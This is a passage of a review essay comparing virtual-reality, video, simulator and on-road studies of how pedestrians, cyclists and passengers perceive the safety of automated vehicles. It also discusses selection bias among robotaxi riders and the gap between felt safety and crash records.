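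*Virtual reality simulations on Pedestrians' perceived risk in interactions with cyclists* (Ayad, Imine and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement for ratings. The 42 participants met virtual cyclists at a blind corner, at a crosswalk and on a shared path, then watched videos of real cyclists doing the same things at the same place in Bologna. Their ratings of perceived risk did not differ significantly between virtual reality and video.

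This does not show that judgements made in the headset match those made on the street, because the "real-world" condition was a smartphone film. Everyone also saw the virtual version first, so some people may have repeated their earlier answers. The team did not report an equivalence test.

Repetition is a general problem in virtual crossing studies. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a headset study of AVs with external displays on multi-lane streets, lists as a limitation that its many similar trials may have made the traffic more predictable than real traffic. The ratings of a person who has already seen a car yield ten times partly reflect those earlier trials.

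### The limits of a hidden driver

The street figures are an imperfect standard for judging the other media. Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles*, examined how well a driver hidden behind a seat cover could repeat planned changes in speed, and found that the quality varied. Participants understood 98% of the clear versions and 26% of the ambiguous ones. The street results in the 2020 comparison give the same percentages (122 and 32 of 124 judgements), so both papers almost certainly describe the same drives.

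Some people on the street may therefore have seen a slightly different manoeuvre from the one shown in the headset. Small errors matter most in the ambiguous versions, where a little extra braking could change what pedestrians expect the car to do. The similar results for the two sets of videos suggest that at least the filmed drives were close to the virtual ones.

Using a real AV avoids this problem, but safety rules usually require a person inside, who may affect what pedestrians think. Hoggenmueller and colleagues removed the steering wheel so viewers could see that the operator was not driving. Signs or a disguise can also help, though pedestrians' beliefs about who is driving affect their ratings, as the labelled crossing clips from Vancouver showed.

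Some findings from video experiments also hold in real traffic. For a dissertation on AVs turning at junctions, Harkin ran two video experiments and a Wizard of Oz study of road users who did not know they were being studied. In all three, how the car moved was a main influence on people's responses.

Wizard of Oz studies are weakest in dangerous encounters, where safety ratings matter most. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler did not let anyone cross in front of the car, even though a hidden human driver controlled it and half of its manoeuvres were meant to let pedestrians go first. There is therefore no street result to compare with the large drop in errors when people walked while wearing the headset.

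## From the laboratory to public roads

Even the pedestrian experiments run on streets kept danger to a minimum by using a hidden human driver or a car that always stopped. Carmakers and regulators need to know whether ratings from a simulator predict how people will rate an AV in ordinary traffic. Researchers have compared simulators with roads for decades, but they have mostly compared how people drive.

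### What the reviews of simulators cover

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that compared driving in a simulator directly with driving a real car on a road. The measures included average speed, speed variation, lane position, driving errors and overall performance. About half of the studies found relative or absolute validity, and a third found neither. More realistic simulators did not reliably give more valid results.

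None of these measures captures how a driver feels. A person might drive at 50 km/h on both a real street and its simulated copy but feel nervous on only one of them. *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, a review of 61 reviews, also examined whether driving in a simulator resembles real driving and whether it predicts performance in on-road or neuropsychological tests, but did not set out to examine trust.

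Even for driving behaviour, the count of valid simulators is hard to interpret. Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing driving simulator validity*, searched the literature and found that most studies inferred validity from a non-significant difference between simulator and road. Small studies often miss real differences, so some of the half counted as valid may have tested too few people. Very large studies can detect a gap of only 1 or 2 km/h, so some of the third counted as invalid may have found differences too small to matter.

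More recent work has started to examine what drivers feel. Czaban (2025), in *Driving Simulators in User-Centered Research*, argues that earlier validation studies neglected drivers' internal states. In the dissertation's comparison, participants reported more stress in the simulator than in real driving, but their bodies responded much the same in both. A researcher using only questionnaires would have concluded that the simulator exaggerates stress, while one using only body signals would have judged it accurate. The participants drove manually, so the result may not apply to people who are being driven.

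A simulator can also be valid for one purpose but not another. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the type of display changed how people drove towards a speed-limit sign but not towards a stop sign. It also describes a BMW comparison of trust and acceptance in a real car and an advanced simulator, with the car steering and controlling its speed on a country road under the driver's supervision. The results appeared to depend on how well the simulator reproduced motion, so the team was unsure whether a simpler simulator would give credible ratings, or whether the findings would hold for cars that need no supervision.

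### One automated car on a campus and in a simulator

The most detailed comparison of trust ratings comes from a project in Bristol, England, that ran the same decision-making software in a real automated Land Rover and in a fixed-base simulator. In *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022) had people rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each of seven manoeuvres. The car drove over a zebra crossing, overtook a parked car or turned right into a side road, sometimes giving way to a member of the research team on foot or on a bicycle. The university closed its campus roads to the public during the trials, and a safety driver sat in the car.

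The table gives the average ratings of the 76 people who completed at least two circuits in both settings.

| Manoeuvre | Other road user | Campus road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | None | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Zebra crossing | Pedestrian | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Overtaking a parked car | None | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Overtaking a parked car | Oncoming cyclist | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Right turn into a side road | None | 8.1 | 7.9 |
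| Right turn into a side road | Pedestrian | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Right turn into a side road | Oncoming cyclist | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The averages are close, at about 8.1 on the road and 7.9 in the simulator. But the simulator did not reproduce the clearest effect of the car's behaviour seen on the road. When the real car waited for a cyclist before overtaking, trust rose by half a point. In the simulator, waiting had no effect, and the difference between the two settings was significant (p < 0.001).

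A pedestrian at the zebra crossing lowered participants' trust on the road but raised it in the simulator. Parkin and colleagues attribute the simulator result to the start of the simulation, because the empty crossing always came first, just after the simulated car had pulled away with a noise and an acceleration that surprised people. Ratings of the empty crossing improved on the second circuit, which fits this explanation, but they were still the lowest of the seven, perhaps because the second circuit began in the same way.

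Parkin and colleagues also point to the right turn, where an oncoming cyclist raised trust significantly in the simulator but not on the road. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch because, among the people who experienced both settings, the effect of other road users did not differ significantly between road and simulator (p = 0.21), and the averages for the turn are nearly identical.

Participants' viewpoints also differed between the two settings. In the simulator, everyone sat in the car, but on the road only those recruited as drivers did, while those recruited as pedestrians and cyclists watched from the footway. Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups in either setting, and Parkin and colleagues conclude that neither people's usual way of travelling nor their viewpoint affected it. But with about 30 people in each group on the road, the study could easily have missed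 a difference of half a point, which is as large as the effect of waiting for the cyclist.

In an earlier trial in the same project, all participants sat in the vehicle, so the viewpoint did not change. *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers* (Morgan, Williams and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which tested turns at T-junctions at up to 20 mph. Average trust was 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the real car. For right turns, people in both settings trusted the car more when it had to wait for other traffic than when the road was empty. The team had predicted the opposite. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the turn felt more controlled when the car waited first. For left turns out of the side road, however, trust was significantly higher in the simulator than in the real car.

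Nausea may have made the simulator's scores in this trial look too favorable, because the people who felt worst in it are mostly missing from those scores. Only 35 of the 46 participants completed all three simulated circuits, and the comparison between settings uses 37 people who completed at least two. In the real car, one person stopped because of discomfort.

Two other studies found similar ratings on the road and in a simulator. In *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues*, Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019) had 20 people rate how safe they felt, and how willing they were to take back control from the automation, in various situations in both settings. The team considers the simulator valid because the ratings were similar. A sample of 20 can show that a situation that feels bad on the road also feels bad in the simulator, but it is too small to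 rule out a moderate difference in the overall level of the ratings.

The other study, *Portobello* (2024), describes a system for running the same simulated scenes, including virtual pedestrians, in a laboratory and in a car moving on the road. The 32 participants rated their trust in the simulated AV at 3.71 out of 5 on the road and 3.52 in the laboratory, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They knew that a researcher was driving the real car, and one said they had forgotten to pretend that an AI was driving. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been trust in the researcher.

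These comparisons suggest that, for slow, uneventful driving, simulators with a realistic cabin and a wide view can produce about the same average trust rating as real roads. They are less reliable for showing which driving behaviour people trust more, which is what a developer choosing between two ways of driving needs to know. None of the Bristol manoeuvres was dangerous, which also limited how much the ratings could differ.

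### A voice warning that scored lower in a real car

One trial of a different technology reported a much larger gap. *Effectiveness and User Perception of an In-Vehicle Voice Warning for Hypoglycemia* (Bérubé, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a spoken warning that alerts drivers with type 1 diabetes to low blood sugar, which impairs attention. An experimenter triggered the warning, but the drivers believed it came from a voice assistant in the car. Their ratings, which included trust, acceptance and how well they felt they could work with the assistant, were 62–78% of the maximum in simulators and 34–56% in a real car.

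It is tempting to conclude that people trust technology less when the danger is real, but almost everything else changed too:

| | First simulator study | Second simulator study | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 healthy people | 18 people with diabetes | 20 people with diabetes |
| Blood sugar | Normal | Normal | Lowered on purpose to 2.0–2.5 mmol/L, then restored |
| Warning | Low fuel | Low blood sugar | Low blood sugar, reworded |
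| Warnings per person | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Questionnaires | General user experience | Acceptance, alliance, trust | Acceptance, alliance, trust |
| Average time to stop | 12.6 s | 23 s | 14.6 s |

The two studies of people with diabetes are the fairest comparison, but they differ in the participants, the wording, the number of warnings and the drivers' physical state. Low blood sugar can cause trembling, anxiety and weakness, which may well lead people to rate any voice lower. Because trust in the warning was low in the simulator study, the team also replaced it with versions that explained what had triggered it. The true effect of moving to a real car is larger than the difference in scores if the new wording worked, and smaller if people disliked it.

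The real-car study also took place away from traffic, on a closed circuit with pylons and a doll at the pedestrian crossing. An instructor sat beside each participant with a second set of pedals. Every driver in all three studies stopped after the warning, including those who rated it poorly. People with low trust scores still followed an instruction that they knew was part of the experiment.

### What people say in vehicles that drive themselves

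Studies in real vehicles usually lack a matching simulator condition, but they show things a rating scale can miss. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) warns that many surveys ask people to imagine automated cars they have never used. It analysed interviews with Tesla users instead.

Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023), in *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, recorded conversations between people riding together in a Tesla Model X on the roads of the US Air Force Academy. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a distance from other cars, while a participant in the driver's seat had to supervise it. Groups of two or three drove a 12.8-mile loop three times. The team sorted 97 conversations from 18 groups (50 people) into themes.

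| Theme | Conversations | Groups (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Making sense of the automation together | 57 | 17 |
| Feeling at risk | 56 | 17 |
| Benefits of the automation | 21 | 12 |
| Testing what the automation could do | 18 | 10 |
| Problems with its design | 17 | 8 |

Nearly every group talked about feeling at risk, but this does not mean that nearly everyone distrusted the car. People can talk about danger while trusting the machine, as friends do on a roller coaster. The researchers had also told participants to explore Autopilot's features and use them as much as possible, so participants did some of the testing because they were told to.

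The most useful finding for anyone who collects ratings is probably that people formed their opinions together. In most simulator studies a person sits and rates alone, but in a family car a nervous passenger can make a calm driver worry, or a confident driver can reassure everyone. Because ratings from the same car are not independent, a researcher who treats three people in one car as three separate observations will overstate the amount of evidence.

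For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) interviewed 119 people in Berlin during 62 rides in a small automated shuttle. The shuttle averaged 10 km/h on the roads of an office campus, which it shared with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A safety steward had to be on board, so the researchers introduced the steward as someone taking minutes. This let passengers feel that the shuttle was driving on its own, much as a Wizard of Oz study hides the driver.

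Passengers linked their sense of safety to the low speed, how well the shuttle detected objects, the behaviour of other road users, their fellow passengers and the emergency button. On 28 of the 62 rides, somebody pressed that button to see what would happen. In the comfort-knob experiment, nobody pressed the emergency stop, although people were uneasy. Measuring fear by button presses would therefore have suggested that people were more afraid in the slow Berlin shuttle than in a simulated car that braked hard for a pedestrian, which is almost certainly wrong.

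Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold collected comfort and trust ratings from 55 people in a real shared shuttle. According to Parkin and colleagues, trust averaged between 6.6 and 8.3 out of 10 and was higher at the slower of two speeds, when passengers faced forwards, and after more exposure. These scores are similar to those from the Bristol campus. They don't show how much people would trust an AV at 50 km/h on a busy street, because passengers said low speed was one of the things that made them feel safe.

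### Riders, non-riders and people on the pavement

Robotaxis, taxis that carry paying passengers without a driver, should provide better evidence because passengers ride in ordinary traffic and nobody hides anything from them. However, people who already trust self-driving cars may be more likely to ride. Suppose that in a city of 1,000 people, 200 trust self-driving cars and 800 do not. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second take a robotaxi, 60 of the 100 riders will trust the cars, compared with 140 of the 900 non-riders. A survey would find a gap of 44 percentage points (60% versus 16%) even if riding changed nobody's mind.

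The studies with real vehicles seem to have attracted people already interested in the technology. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited passengers from earlier car-sharing and electric-vehicle projects and from an online group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle. Morgan and colleagues note that most of their volunteers had answered an advertisement about AVs and may have liked new technology. In their data, general trust in technology correlated at 0.35 to 0.50 with trust in the real car's manoeuvres, so a sample of enthusiasts would give noticeably higher scores.

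Shuttle ratings that rose with exposure suggest that riding may well increase trust. To measure how much, a researcher could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone afterwards, including those who refused the ride. Comparing the two halves would remove the effect of which volunteers chose to ride, though people who would never volunteer would still be missing. Surveying only people who keep using a service also misses those who stopped, probably including anyone who was frightened on the first ride.

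Pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to meet an AV, so selection is less of a problem for them. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a survey by Penmetsa and colleagues of people who had encountered automated cars on open streets. Only 6% thought the cars were safer than human drivers, and 7% had witnessed a negative interaction. Another 12% found the cars more cautious or slower, or had difficulty anticipating them, while 71% noticed no difference or had no bad experience. Nordhoff and colleagues also cite a study by Merat and colleagues in which pedestrians felt less safe around automated shuttles than around ordinary vehicles. The two results need not conflict, because an automated car that looks ordinary is easier to ignore than a box-shaped driverless shuttle.

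Most respondents to national surveys about self-driving vehicles have never ridden in one. The American Automobile Association reported in 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 61% were afraid to ride in one. These answers help predict who will try a robotaxi, but they contain little information about how a particular company's cars drive.

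### Felt safety and crash records

Perceived safety is much quicker to measure than crash risk. At 10 km/h, the Berlin shuttle's 62 rides of about 37 minutes cover at most about 380 kilometres, which was enough for 119 people to form an opinion. But if a vehicle has no crashes in n kilometres, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is about 3/n per kilometre, so even 380 crash-free kilometres would have been compatible with an average of one crash every 130 kilometres.

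Deaths are even rarer. Czaban reports 39,345 road deaths in the United States in 2024, when Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles. That is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. An AV fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its rate was no higher.

Injuries are common enough to compare sooner than deaths. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for the company, and the comparison depends on estimates of how often people crash on similar streets, but those estimates would have to be very wrong to explain a difference this large. At the average US rate,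 human drivers would have caused less than one death over that distance, so these were too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths.

In early 2025, robotaxis with a good injury record were driving in a country where most drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey covered self-driving vehicles in general and Waymo's record covers one company, but they still show how far public feeling can lag behind a crash record.

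People can also feel safer than they are. Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) in which some people read an introduction that promoted trust in a simulated automated car and others read one that lowered it. The first group spent more time looking at another task, and some of them hit obstacles, while nobody in the second group did. Everyone had the same car, so the extra trust made the drivers less safe. Morgan and colleagues also report that Mica Endsley, after six months with a Tesla Model S, warned that drivers trust a more reliable system more and so are less aware of the road. This applies to cars that need supervision, because a robotaxi passenger who trusts the car too much and stops watching the road does not make a crash more likely.

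Passengers cannot learn a crash rate from their own rides. A software update might cut a robotaxi's serious crashes from one per million miles to one per two million, but someone who rides five miles a week would expect to wait nearly 4,000 years for a serious crash even without the update. Each week this person notices the car's braking, its steering and the gaps it leaves, which are only loosely related to crash risk.

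A single change can move perceived and actual safety in opposite directions. Suppose an AV often brakes sharply for shadows or plastic bags. Engineers could make it wait until it is more certain before braking. Passengers would feel fewer jolts and would probably rate the car as safer, but it would react later to the occasional real pedestrian it was unsure about. That added risk could take millions of miles to appear in the crash record.
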